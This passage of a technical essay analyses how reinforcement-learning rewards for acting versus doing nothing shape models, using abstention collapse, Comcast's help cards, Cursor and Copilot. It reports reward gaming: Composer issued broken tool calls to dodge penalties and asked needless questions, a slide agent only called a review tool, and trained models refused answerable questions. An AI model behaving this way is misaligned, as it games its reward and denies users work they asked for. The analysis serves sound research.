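*Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models trained with an unreliable grader. It measures the grader's reliability by J, which is 1 minus the share of right answers the grader fails, minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A grader that fails 20% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Training slows as J falls towards 0, but goes in the wrong direction only if J is negative, meaning the grader is worse than chance.

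*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) reports the same weakening in control problems, where actions are continuous quantities such as how hard to push. Noise relative to signal typically grew as the policy approached an optimum and became less random. It also grew when starting situations varied more, which is a bad sign for an app whose customers arrive for very different reasons. The paper's theory covers the basic policy gradient, which doesn't subtract r̄ as most teams do to reduce noise.

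### Groups with nothing to compare

Many developers of language models now reduce this noise by comparing a group of outputs for the same prompt. They subtract the group's average reward from each output's reward, and often divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every output in a group earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

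This can happen to most of the data. In *ReCast*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend products, ads or videos by writing out the code of the item they predict a user will choose next. An output earns 1 if it names the right item and 0 otherwise. After 1,000 training steps with an existing method, 88% of the groups of outputs contained no correct output, and 10% contained exactly one. After 40,000 steps, the figures were 85% and 13%, so most of the computation still produced no learning signal.

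Zhang and colleagues repaired the empty groups by replacing the least informative output with the correct one, then trained on only the best correct output and the nearest miss from each group. The share of groups that needed repair fell from 88% at 1,000 steps to 44% at 20,000. On average, their smallest model matched the existing method's 20,000-step performance in 4.1% as many steps. For larger models, which found more correct items unaided, inserting the correct output without also limiting training to two outputs per group was sometimes slightly harmful.

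These recommenders have no null action, and their zero rewards come from wrong guesses. But a policy that almost always takes the null action produces groups with just as little to learn from. If a model acts once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only null actions. The fix also requires knowing the right answer, which is in a recommender's log but not in the support app's.

### A reward for abstaining

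Unlike in the cases so far, the gradient itself pushes the policy towards inaction when acting loses reward on average. This push can move the policy well past the point where it should stop.

The best account of how training gets stuck comes from attempts to make language models guess less. Developers give the model a reward of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is q, the average reward for answering is q − λ(1 − q). Answering is better than abstaining when q is above λ/(1 + λ), the *break-even probability*. With a penalty of 4.5, that is about 82%.

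Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training on this reward can teach a model to refuse almost everything, including questions it would very probably get right. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right, while the other 20% are easy and it has a 95% chance. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering a hard question earns −3.1 on average and an easy one +0.7.

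| Behaviour | Answer rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answers a random tenth | 10% | −0.24 |
| Answers a random hundredth | 1% | −0.02 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 20% | +0.15 |

As a model moves down the first four rows, its mean reward keeps rising even though it is collapsing toward the null action. An engineer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. The curve flattens just below zero. The better policy in the last row is only 0.15 higher, a difference that is easy to miss on a chart that starts at −2.36.

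Developers usually add a safeguard against such drift. The *KL penalty* charges the model for producing outputs with different probabilities from those of the original model, and so should pull it back. For a choice between answering and abstaining, the combined push on the logit v is

p(1 − p)·[m − β(v − v₀)]

where p is the probability of answering, m is the average reward for answering, v₀ is the original model's logit, and β is the weight of the penalty. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms. As p approaches zero, the reward's push and the pull towards the original model vanish together.

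The pull vanishes because the penalty depends on probabilities. Going from one answer in a thousand to one in a million is a large change in v, but it hardly alters what the model does, so it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Even the penalty for refusing everything is limited. If the original model answered 88% of questions, it is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, before weighting. Typical weights of 0.001 to 0.05 reduce that to about 0.1 at most, while refusing everything in the example above avoids a loss of about 2 points per question.

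A shared factor slows both forces equally, so it cannot cause collapse by itself. If each question had its own logit, the logit would settle at v₀ + m/β, where the bracket equals zero. With a small β, the policy would then answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones, as intended.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions. First, answering every question must lose reward on average. Second, the questions must share a *bounded readout*, meaning that the same few parameters turn a signal with a limited range into the decision to answer. Training on hard questions then lowers the probability of answering easy ones too. Third, the model must be able to choose to abstain during training.

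### Why the last part takes so long

The mean reward approaches zero roughly as −1/t, where t is training time. Let L be the average loss, which is the mean reward with its sign reversed. When answers are rare, L is roughly proportional to the answer rate, and so is the slope that training follows. Following a slope reduces the loss at a rate of about the slope squared, which gives

dL/dt ≈ −L², so L ≈ 1/(t + 1/L₀)

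where L₀ is the starting loss. If the loss reaches 0.1 after about 10 units of time, it reaches 0.01 after about 100. The full theorem puts L between two curves, one proportional to 1/t and the other lower by a factor of log² t, and holds until the model begins to recover.

Recovery is possible because the model slowly gets better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Once most of the few questions it still answers are easy, answering raises its expected reward again. But with a bounded readout, recovery time grows exponentially with how sharply the model has to separate the two.

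Other common safeguards fail for the same reason. A bonus for random choices also has a factor that shrinks to zero as the answer rate falls. The χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend against reward hacking has one too, if one applies Che and colleagues' test to it. Reversing the KL penalty works, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as the probability of the original model's usual outputs approaches zero. It keeps the answer rate above a floor roughly proportional to β.

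### Group normalization erases the penalty

The calculation above assumes ordinary policy gradient. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how fast the collapse happens and what rule the model learns.

When the answer rate is low but each group still contains several answers, dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the collapse, and L falls like 1/t². This changes at an answer rate of about 1/G, where G is the number of outputs in a group. Below that rate, a group rarely contains more than one answer. Suppose one output answers and earns r, while the other G − 1 abstain and earn 0. The group's average reward is r/G, and its standard deviation is |r|·√(G − 1)/G. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer a score of √(G − 1) if it was right and −√(G − 1) if it was wrong.

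With groups of eight, a wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty r is 1 or 9, so the model trains as if the penalty were 1. This makes the break-even probability 50% instead of 82%.

This does not prevent collapse, because questions with less than a 50% chance still push the answer rate down. It also causes an error on questions between 50% and 82%. Training pushes the model to answer these questions when answers are rare, even though answering them loses reward under the intended rule, and to refuse them when answers are more common. A model with a separate logit for each question settles at an answer rate of around 1/G on them, so the group size G determines how often it answers them.

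Some teams discard groups in which every reward is the same and sample new ones until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update per sampled output unchanged. Each training step changes the model more but needs proportionally more samples, so the model collapses after the same number of samples.

### Silent models that still knew the answers

Che and colleagues tested their theory by training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on a mixture of trivia questions much like the one in the example. The model's chance of being right was 15–35% for 80% of the questions and at least 90% for the rest. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of an answer. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step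 could not have caused a collapse.

In all three runs, the median probability of answering across 500 easy held-out questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training when the researchers forced it to respond.

Three control runs were identical to the collapsed runs except that the hard questions contributed no reward signal. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three, so the collapse on easy questions came from training on hard ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a control at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

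Mean reward rose early in two of the three runs. In the third, the model collapsed before the measurement period ended.

The 7-billion-parameter version started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to refuse. Its probability of answering still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. It recovered sometime between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median on the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it was still refusing many of them. The control climbed to 0.93 in the first ten steps. This size was run only once, and the time of recovery is very sensitive to the details, so a second run could look quite different.

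The researchers designed the training mixture to make answering everything a losing policy, and they tested one family of models on short questions. The models refused by producing a single designated token rather than composing a sentence. Two other projects, TruthRL and TIAR, used a penalty of 1 and reduced wrong answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues think those projects' training data probably did not make answering everything a losing policy. That is plausible, because with a penalty of 1, answering everything breaks even if the model is right only half the time.

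### Reporting confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues fix this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. At deployment, the system shows the answer only if c is above the break-even probability.

The reward for reporting confidence c is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the *Brier score*, which is *strictly proper*, meaning that only reporting the true probability maximises its expected value. If the true probability is q, the slope of the expected score with respect to c is 2(q − c). For a model that reports 10% on questions it gets right 90% of the time, the slope is 1.6, and no factor shrinks it when the reported confidence is low.

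The Brier score alone would create a different problem, because a model could raise its score by becoming more reliably wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% confidence scores 0.91. Che and colleagues add a reward for being right, which must have a weight greater than 1 to prevent this. With their weight of 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

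In simulations with a strong signal of which questions were easy, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions. The model that could abstain during training answered none, while the one that output a confidence level answered 44.2% and received 97% of the best possible reward.

The language models also improved. At 1.5 billion parameters, the share of easy questions on which the confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In the single run at 7 billion parameters, the final share was 98% and the final accuracy was 94%. The confidence came from a small extra component that read the model's internal state, so these results do not show that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

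Even with a proper score, training can fail to produce truthful reports if part of the score is flat. In another simulation, Che and colleagues made the score constant for any confidence below the threshold. Reporting the truth was still among the best choices, but the gradient below the threshold was zero, and the reported confidence settled at the threshold instead of the true value.

### From correctness scores to user outcomes

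In Che and colleagues' work, a program scores each answer for correctness, and abstaining always earns exactly 0. Applying their result to notifications or help cards is an inference that holds only if the same three conditions are met.

The first condition becomes a condition on the average action effect. In the invented app, showing everyone a card loses reward when fewer than one customer in six has modem errors. Such a loss is probably common, since most people who open an app do not need an interruption. The second condition is likely to hold if a small model makes the decision for everyone, particularly if it reduces its information about each customer to a single score. But Che and colleagues show that policies with an unbounded readout can escape much sooner, so a linear model with hundreds of inputs may not meet this condition. The third condition holds whenever the policy can choose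 to show nothing during training.

The theory also does not fully cover user outcomes. The reward for showing nothing varies because some customers stay and others leave, so a policy near the null action still receives updates, but they are almost entirely noise. The result about group normalization applies even less directly, because an app cannot try eight choices on the same customer at the same moment. It would need a reward model to predict the outcome of each.

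Comcast's policy-gradient model had a similar result, but it is unknown whether it met these conditions. Choosing the reward for showing nothing and the penalty for a useless card is a separate problem, because even a policy that never gets stuck in training will do too little if those values make the break-even probability too high.

The repair is harder to apply to the support app. A language model can answer every training question because a wrong answer in training bothers nobody. The equivalent for the app would be to show every customer a card while it learns, but it also needs sessions without a card to measure the action effect. In a small share of sessions, it could decide at random whether to show a card. It could then train a model on those sessions to predict the action effect for every customer, and apply the threshold only when deciding whom to interrupt. The random sessions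 would keep supplying data about cards even if the threshold were far too strict.

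## Setting the reward for acting and for not acting

If a policy can choose to do nothing, its rewards imply a break-even probability. When Comcast rewarded clicks alone, that probability was zero, so "no card" could never have a higher expected reward than showing a card. The blended reward that Rome and colleagues eventually chose penalizes both showing an unwanted card and withholding a useful one.

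### Comcast's blended reward

The reward has five possible values, two of which the team could adjust:

| What happened | Reward | Value in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The customer left without clicking or typing | −α | −0.25 |
| The app showed a card and the customer clicked it | 1 | 1 |
| The app showed a card and the customer stayed but didn't click it | −λ | −0.9 |
| The app showed no card and the customer started troubleshooting anyway | −1 | −1 |
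| The app showed no card and the customer stayed for something else | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a share q of the customers who stay need troubleshooting. Suppose also that these customers always click a card if they see one and always ask for help if they don't, and that cards have no effect on who leaves. Among the customers who stay, showing a card then earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, and showing nothing earns −q. The card is the better choice when

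q > λ/(2 + λ)

With λ at 0.9, the break-even need is 0.9/2.9, or 31%. Without the −1 for a missed opportunity, it would be 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The abandonment penalty doesn't affect the threshold here, because the same customers leave either way.

The real break-even threshold was probably higher than 31%, because some customers who need help ignore the card and type their question. If only half of the customers who need help click the card, the threshold rises to 46%.

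Even at 31%, showing everyone a card earns more than showing nobody a card only if nearly a third of those who stay need troubleshooting. Rome and colleagues suspected that few customers did, so always acting was probably a losing policy at Comcast. This is one of the conditions under which Che and colleagues proved that training can collapse.

The reward still includes abandonment, but at a quarter of the weight of a click. If 40% of customers leave, a penalty of 1 for leaving has a variance of 0.24. Reducing the penalty to 0.25 divides that variance by 16, to 0.015, which keeps the noise in abandonment from obscuring the clicks. Abandonment itself doesn't become more informative, because the card's effect on the penalty and the penalty's standard deviation both shrink by a factor of four.

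The low weight also has the side effect of penalizing an unwanted card less when it annoys customers enough to leave. The policy loses 0.9 when a customer ignores a card and types a billing question, but only 0.25 when a customer sees the same card and leaves. Suppose 100 customers with billing questions would all have stayed without a card. Showing them all a card loses 90 points if they all ignore it and stay, but only 77 if it drives 20 of them away. Showing no card is still better, at 0 points. Raising α to match λ would remove the smaller penalty for driving customers away, but would make the variance of the abandonment penalty about 13 times as large.

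### Cursor's 25% threshold

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, has the same choice between suggesting something and staying out of the way. For the version that Cursor announced in September 2025, Jackson and colleagues explain how to start from a threshold and work back to the rewards. If the model should show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it, an accepted suggestion can earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns

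0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The same method works for any threshold t, with rewards of 1 − t and −t. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated. It also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code and making further suggestions there.

A team can also leave the main model alone and filter its output. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a small model with 11 inputs to score each situation, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Their best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. A filter's threshold is easy to change without retraining, but Cursor preferred to train Tab itself because a separate filter could not use everything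 Tab had already learned about code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

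This is good evidence that the model did not drift towards collapse. A higher acceptance rate alone would not be good evidence, because Comcast's policy-gradient model also had a high estimated click rate while showing almost no cards.

### Whether acceptance measures usefulness

Cursor's post uses 25% as an example and doesn't say what the right threshold is. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, derive one from the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion costs the time needed to read it, plus any time spent waiting for it to appear. If the programmer accepts it, they save the time it would have taken to write the code, minus the time they spend correcting the suggestion. The break-even probability is therefore

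(reading time + waiting time)/(writing time − correcting time)

Suppose a suggestion takes 3 seconds to read and 5 seconds to correct, and the code would take 20 seconds to write. With no waiting, the threshold is 3/(20 − 5), or 20%. For a single word that takes 1 second to read and 2 seconds to type, the threshold is 50%. A single threshold for all suggestions will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

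Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well enough to use the formula. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in reading time. Instead, they predicted acceptance and hid the suggestions that programmers were least likely to accept.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. At one setting, the method would have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of those, but the rest made up a fifth of all accepted suggestions, or 4.6 of every 100 shown. The acceptance rate would rise to about 38%. (The researchers report 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate.) A milder setting would have hidden a quarter of the suggestions and lost only 6% of the accepted ones.

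How much that loss matters depends on whether acceptance is a good measure of help. A programmer may reject a suggestion after getting a useful idea from it, as Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge. A rejection may also have little to do with the suggestion. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or looking at documentation. A model given these labels predicted acceptance with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for a model without them. The programmer's state of mind is an external factor that the usual logs don't record, so it adds noise to acceptance, much as billing questions add noise to abandonment.

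Rewarding acceptance can also favour suggestions that are too short. Suppose a model can write five lines of code, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier lines are. The programmer accepts the suggestion only if every line is right, which happens 33% of the time. With a reward of 0.75 for acceptance and −0.25 for rejection, the full suggestion earns 0.08 on average, while the first line alone earns 0.55. The model earns more by offering one line at a time, although the programmer then has to check and accept five suggestions instead of one.

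Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 short Python problems with known solutions. They took every possible beginning of each correct solution, from its first token to the complete code, and used a model trained on the Copilot logs to predict which one programmers would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already included some of the solution, the highest-ranked beginning ended within the first fifth of the code in more than 60 problems and was a single token in at least 40. The bias did not appear when the prompt contained only the problem description. The model was trained entirely on Copilot's own suggestions, so some of its bias toward short ones may reflect what Copilot tended to show.

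GitHub reached a similar conclusion with Copilot. *The road to better completions* explains that the team originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. The team now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the programmer's code. A newer model increased that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of the new training overcorrected, producing long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

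### Composer's free ways out

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, found two ways to avoid being penalised for bad work, and both came from gaps in its reward.

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing *tool calls*, which must be in the correct format. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

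Training made broken calls more common, even though they were discarded and so could not earn a positive reward. This probably happened because negative rewards for failed attempts made valid calls less likely on hard tasks. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so the outputs that were not penalized, including broken calls, became more likely.

The clarifying questions mentioned earlier worked in much the same way. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one −1, and Composer has a 40% chance of getting an edit right. Attempting it earns −0.2 on average, while asking a question earns 0. If the request is ambiguous, asking once may well be right. But Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive to ask never reversed, so Composer could go on asking about any edit that remained risky.

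Both problems would have occurred even if the rewards had been measured without noise, because a broken call would still have received no penalty and a question would still have scored better than a risky edit.

The team fixed the problem with broken calls by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. They also adjusted the reward for edits until the editing rate was stable, but they don't give the formula. One possibility, based on Comcast's reward, is to penalise the null action when the user turns out to have wanted something done. For Composer, this would mean penalising a question when the request was already clear.

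Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to hide in a live product, because real users notice when they don't get what they want. In this case, though, the team caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The problem could even have improved some measures of user satisfaction. One such measure is the share of Composer's edits that remain in the user's code, which rose by 2.28% in a test of a later version. An agent can raise that share by writing better code or by attempting only easy edits, so it is hard to interpret without the editing rate.

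### An agent that earned rewards for checking

Composer avoided penalties by not editing, but an agent can also earn a positive reward for accomplishing nothing. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to make slide presentations. On each turn, the model called one of 14 tools, for example to search the web, create a slide or review the presentation so far. The environment's reward for each turn was the change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed.

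The review tool always succeeded, even if there were no slides to review. After 1,000 training steps, the model called it on all 35 turns and never made a slide. It collected a total reward of 0.35.

An earlier version from the same run, saved after 200 steps, completed 46 of 48 test presentations with an average quality score of 0.724. Since the changes in quality add up to the final score, that version earned about twice as much from quality alone as the later one earned from reviewing. Doing the work still earned more reward over a whole presentation, but training had settled on behaviour that earned less.

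Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus given for successful calls, the lack of a KL penalty, and comparing only two outputs at a time. With groups of two, normalization always gives the better output +1 and the worse one −1, so a safe call that earned 0.01 more than the alternative counted as much as a large improvement in the slides.

The average training reward did not reveal the problem, because it rose from about −0.95 to −0.1 as the model stopped working on its task. The researchers also mistook the wide spread of rewards at step 300 for healthy variety, until tests showed that the model made two useful calls and then reviewed the presentation for the remaining 33 turns.

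They suggest penalizing calls to tools that only report information, or reducing the bonus for a successful call each time the model repeats it, but they tested neither remedy. Removing the bonus altogether might be enough. Rewarding only changes in quality is a standard technique that leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee doesn't hold when every successful call earns an extra reward.

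This agent was never idle, so counting its tool calls would have given an action rate of 100%. The action rate can reveal this kind of failure only if it excludes actions that change nothing for the user.

### When caution is the best policy

A low action rate can also be right. If one unwanted message may make a user leave permanently, the policy should account for all the later reward it could have received from that user.

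*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies a platform that chooses how intensively to contact each user, such as how many newsletters to send. More contact earns the platform more, but each user has a hidden limit and leaves forever if the platform exceeds it. Suppose the intensity x ranges from 0 to 1, a user who stays earns the platform x per period, and limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user then has a 1 − x chance of tolerating intensity x, so the platform should maximise x(1 − x), which gives x = 0.5.

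Johari and Schmit prove that in the basic model, the best policy uses the same intensity throughout. Starting low and increasing the intensity has no advantage, because the only sign of a user's impatience is that the user leaves. Suppose the platform plans to use 0.4 now and 0.5 later. Users with a limit below 0.4 would leave whether the platform started at 0.4 or 0.5. For everyone else, if 0.5 is worth the risk later, it is worth the risk now.

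The platform needs to be more cautious if a user's limit changes from one period to the next, perhaps because they are busier on some days than others. Every message then carries a new risk of losing them. If the platform values each period 10% less than the one before and limits vary independently, Johari and Schmit's formula gives a best intensity of 0.24, about half the earlier value.

The analysis also covers users who sometimes give a warning, such as ignoring a notification, instead of leaving. If annoyed users nearly always stay, the platform should start with an intensity above 0.5, because it can reduce the intensity for anyone who objects. It should start below 0.5 if annoyed users nearly always leave and it gives enough weight to the future.

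Even the most cautious of these policies still contacts users, because the platform earns nothing if it never does. The model therefore gives a reason to act less often, but not to stop acting. It also assumes that users leave only when the platform annoys them. If unrelated departures were counted against a policy, it would become too cautious.

A team can include this risk in a simple reward by increasing the penalty for unwanted actions. Suppose a useful notification is worth 1, a user who keeps notifications on will receive 50 more useful ones, and each unwanted notification has a 1% chance of making the user switch them off. The expected loss from an unwanted notification is 0.5, so the break-even probability is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If that chance is 5%, the expected loss is 2.5 and the break-even probability rises to 71%.

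The help card carries much less risk of this kind, because a customer who closes the support app still has the same internet provider and can open the app again the next day. A heavy penalty for unwanted cards would need another justification, such as evidence that people stop reading cards after seeing too many useless ones.

Some teams control how often the system acts directly, rather than relying on the reward to produce the right amount of caution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Facebook's Horizon system did this for push notifications. The model estimated the value of sending each notification and the value of dropping it, and a controller adjusted the threshold for sending to keep the action rate close to the previous system's. This prevents collapse even if the reward undervalues every notification by the same amount, since the model only has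 to rank them. But the team has to assume that the old action rate was about right.

### Rewards for not answering

Developers who train language models to abstain have to choose how much to reward a refusal. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *To Answer or to Abstain* that a small reward can have a large effect. They studied models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and a refusal earned a fixed amount. They trained one set of models from scratch and another that had first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches.

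| Reward for refusing | From scratch: refused | From scratch: right | After examples: refused | After examples: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing sets the break-even probability at 5%. The model trained with no reward for refusing was right about half the time, so answering every question would have earned roughly ten times as much as refusing them all. The reward was therefore reasonable for a trained model. But a model that has not yet learned to search may be right less than 5% of the time, and refusing is much easier than carrying out a search in several steps, so it can learn to refuse before it learns to answer. With the examples, the models could already search, and a reward four times as large led them to refuse only about a quarter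 of the questions.

Before training, Zhang and colleagues estimate p, how often a version of the model that never abstains gets each question right. They then set the reward for refusing to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Answering and refusing have the same expected reward at a p of 50% when γ is 1, and at about 25% when γ is 0.2, the setting they prefer.

They also reduce the reward for refusing as the model's refusal rate rises above what these estimates predict. If the model refuses everything, the reward falls to −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. The correction has to work before the model reaches that point, because training has nothing to compare in a group made up entirely of refusals.

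With both parts in place, the model trained from scratch refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right. When it answered, it was right 59% of the time, up from 50% without a reward for refusing. The model that had learned from examples improved from 56% to 66% right when it answered, but its share of right answers across all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the value of abstaining during training. They start with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which gives a break-even probability of 50%. The model produces eight outputs for each question, and the share of right answers among the outputs that attempt one is used to estimate p, the probability that the model answers correctly. They then set the value of abstaining to 1 − 2p, so abstaining is worth 1 on a question the model never gets right and −1 on one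 it always gets right.

With this adjustment, the model should still answer the same questions. Attempting an answer is worth 2p − 1 on average, which is greater than the 1 − 2p for abstaining only when p is above 50%, the same threshold as before. But the difference between the two options is now twice as large, so training pushes harder in the same direction. If p is 30%, for example, attempting an answer is worth 0.4 less than abstaining under the original reward and 0.8 less under the new one.

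Changing the reward directly lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points. On hard questions, a higher reward for abstaining raised the group's average reward, so the rare right answers stood out less and the model learned less from them. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate each output's score from the original rewards, then add 1 − 2p to the scores of the abstentions.

The evidence that this helps is weak. On 17 of a benchmark's 31 datasets, the method had a better combined score for when to abstain than the fixed reward did. It had better accuracy on 11 of 24. The results come from single training runs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The method also can't rescue a model that has already collapsed, because it can't estimate p if all eight outputs abstain.

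*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the value of abstaining fixed and updates the estimated value of answering as a language model works through a problem. A small additional network estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and if the estimate falls below the value of abstaining, the system stops the model mid-reasoning. The paper proves that, with exact estimates, this rule never does worse on average than letting the model finish every answer.

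In one test on difficult mathematics problems, a model answered 16% correctly. When the system stopped it on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the remaining ones right, compared with 34% for the best of the simpler methods. But it then gave only about 6 right answers per 100 problems instead of 16. This is an improvement only if each abstention is worth at least 0.11 of a right answer, for example because a person or a stronger model takes over and succeeds at least 11% of the time.

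The value of abstaining depends on what happens after the model abstains, and need not depend on how difficult the question is for the model. A question that one model nearly always gets wrong may be easy for the person who takes over, or just as hard. Raising the reward for abstaining on difficult questions can be useful in training, but it doesn't measure what the abstention is worth to the user.

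Without a help card, the customer carries on alone. In the first section's example, 50% of customers with modem errors stay without a card, compared with 80% of other customers. If the goal is to keep customers in the app, the value of the null action is therefore the baseline b(x), which varies by situation and which the team has to estimate from data.

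## Removing the part of the outcome the system did not cause

If a team knew the baseline b(x), it could subtract it from every recorded outcome. The outcome equation then becomes

Y − b(x) = a·t(x) + e

so showing nothing is worth 0 on average in every situation, and showing the card is worth its action effect. The best action stays the same, because the subtraction lowers the value of both options equally. Even a bad estimate of b(x) leaves the best action unchanged, as long as the number subtracted depends only on the situation.

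Subtracting the part of the outcome the system did not cause reduces noise. Suppose the support app from the first section shows the card to a random half of its customers. To estimate the card's effect from a single session, the team can multiply the outcome by +2 if the customer saw the card and by −2 if not. Averaged over many sessions, this gives the share of customers who stayed after seeing the card minus the share who stayed without seeing it. Among customers with modem errors, the average is the correct 0.1, but each session contributes +2, −2 or 0, so the variance is 2.19. If the team first subtracts the 50% baseline, each session contributes +1 or −1. The average is still 0.1, and the variance falls to 0.99.

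Across all the app's customers, the figures are as follows:

| Subtracted from the outcome | Variance of one session's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.97 |
| The average for all customers | 0.77 |
| The baseline for the customer's situation | 0.73 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from subtracting a single average, as most policy-gradient methods already do. Comparing two groups gives the same gain automatically, since the overall average cancels in the difference. Adding the modem's status saves only another 5%, because that status predicts little about who stays.

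Reducing noise helps prevent collapse if a cautious learner is reacting to that noise, for instance by shrinking its estimates towards zero. It does not help if the reward penalises ignored cards too heavily, because the subtraction does not change the difference in reward between acting and not acting.

### Comcast's quasi-advantage

Rome and colleagues also subtracted averages from the reward, but used a separate average for each action. They subtracted the mean reward of all training sessions with an internet card from the reward of each of those sessions, then did the same for the TV card and for no card. They called the result a *quasi-advantage*, a rough version of the "advantage" in reinforcement learning, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation.

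The quasi-advantage does almost the reverse of subtracting a baseline, because it removes the average difference between actions and keeps the differences between situations. The model therefore learns whether a card would do better than cards usually do, which is not enough to decide whether to show one.

Comcast's blended reward shows what goes wrong. Suppose 10% of customers need troubleshooting, but a particular customer's modem data put the chance at 20%. With the simplifying assumptions used earlier for that reward, and counting only customers who stay, the expected rewards are:

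| | Show card | Show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average customer | −0.71 | −0.10 |
| This customer | −0.52 | −0.20 |
| Difference from the average | +0.19 | −0.10 |

A model trained on the adjusted rewards predicts the values in the bottom row, where the card looks better, although showing nothing is actually better by 0.32. If the app acted on these predictions, it would show a card to every customer with an above-average need, so the break-even need would fall from 31% to 10%.

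Comcast therefore stored the averages and added each one back to the model's prediction for that action before choosing the action with the highest total. This restores the original ranking even if the averages are biased, because the number added back is the same one that was subtracted. The averages could be biased if, for example, the logging policy showed cards mostly to customers who were about to leave.

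Rome and colleagues say that the adjustment improved performance, but they give no figures and do not explain why. Perhaps the model could use more of its limited data to learn how customers differ because it no longer had to learn the average reward for each action. The adjustment suits models that predict rewards. A policy-gradient model outputs probabilities, so it has no predicted reward to add the averages back to.

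### External rewards in longer tasks

When a policy makes many decisions in a row, external factors can add variation to the reward at every step. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem after working on mobile phone networks. A program adjusts the network's settings, and its reward falls as the share of users with low bandwidth rises. But that share depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, which changes with the news, special events and traffic accidents.

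They divide the situation into an external part w, such as customer demand, and a controllable part s. The actions must have no influence on w, now or later:

P(s′, w′ | s, w, a) = P(w′ | w) · P(s′ | s, w, a)

Here s′ and w′ are the values at the next step. The reward must also be a sum of an external reward and a controllable one:

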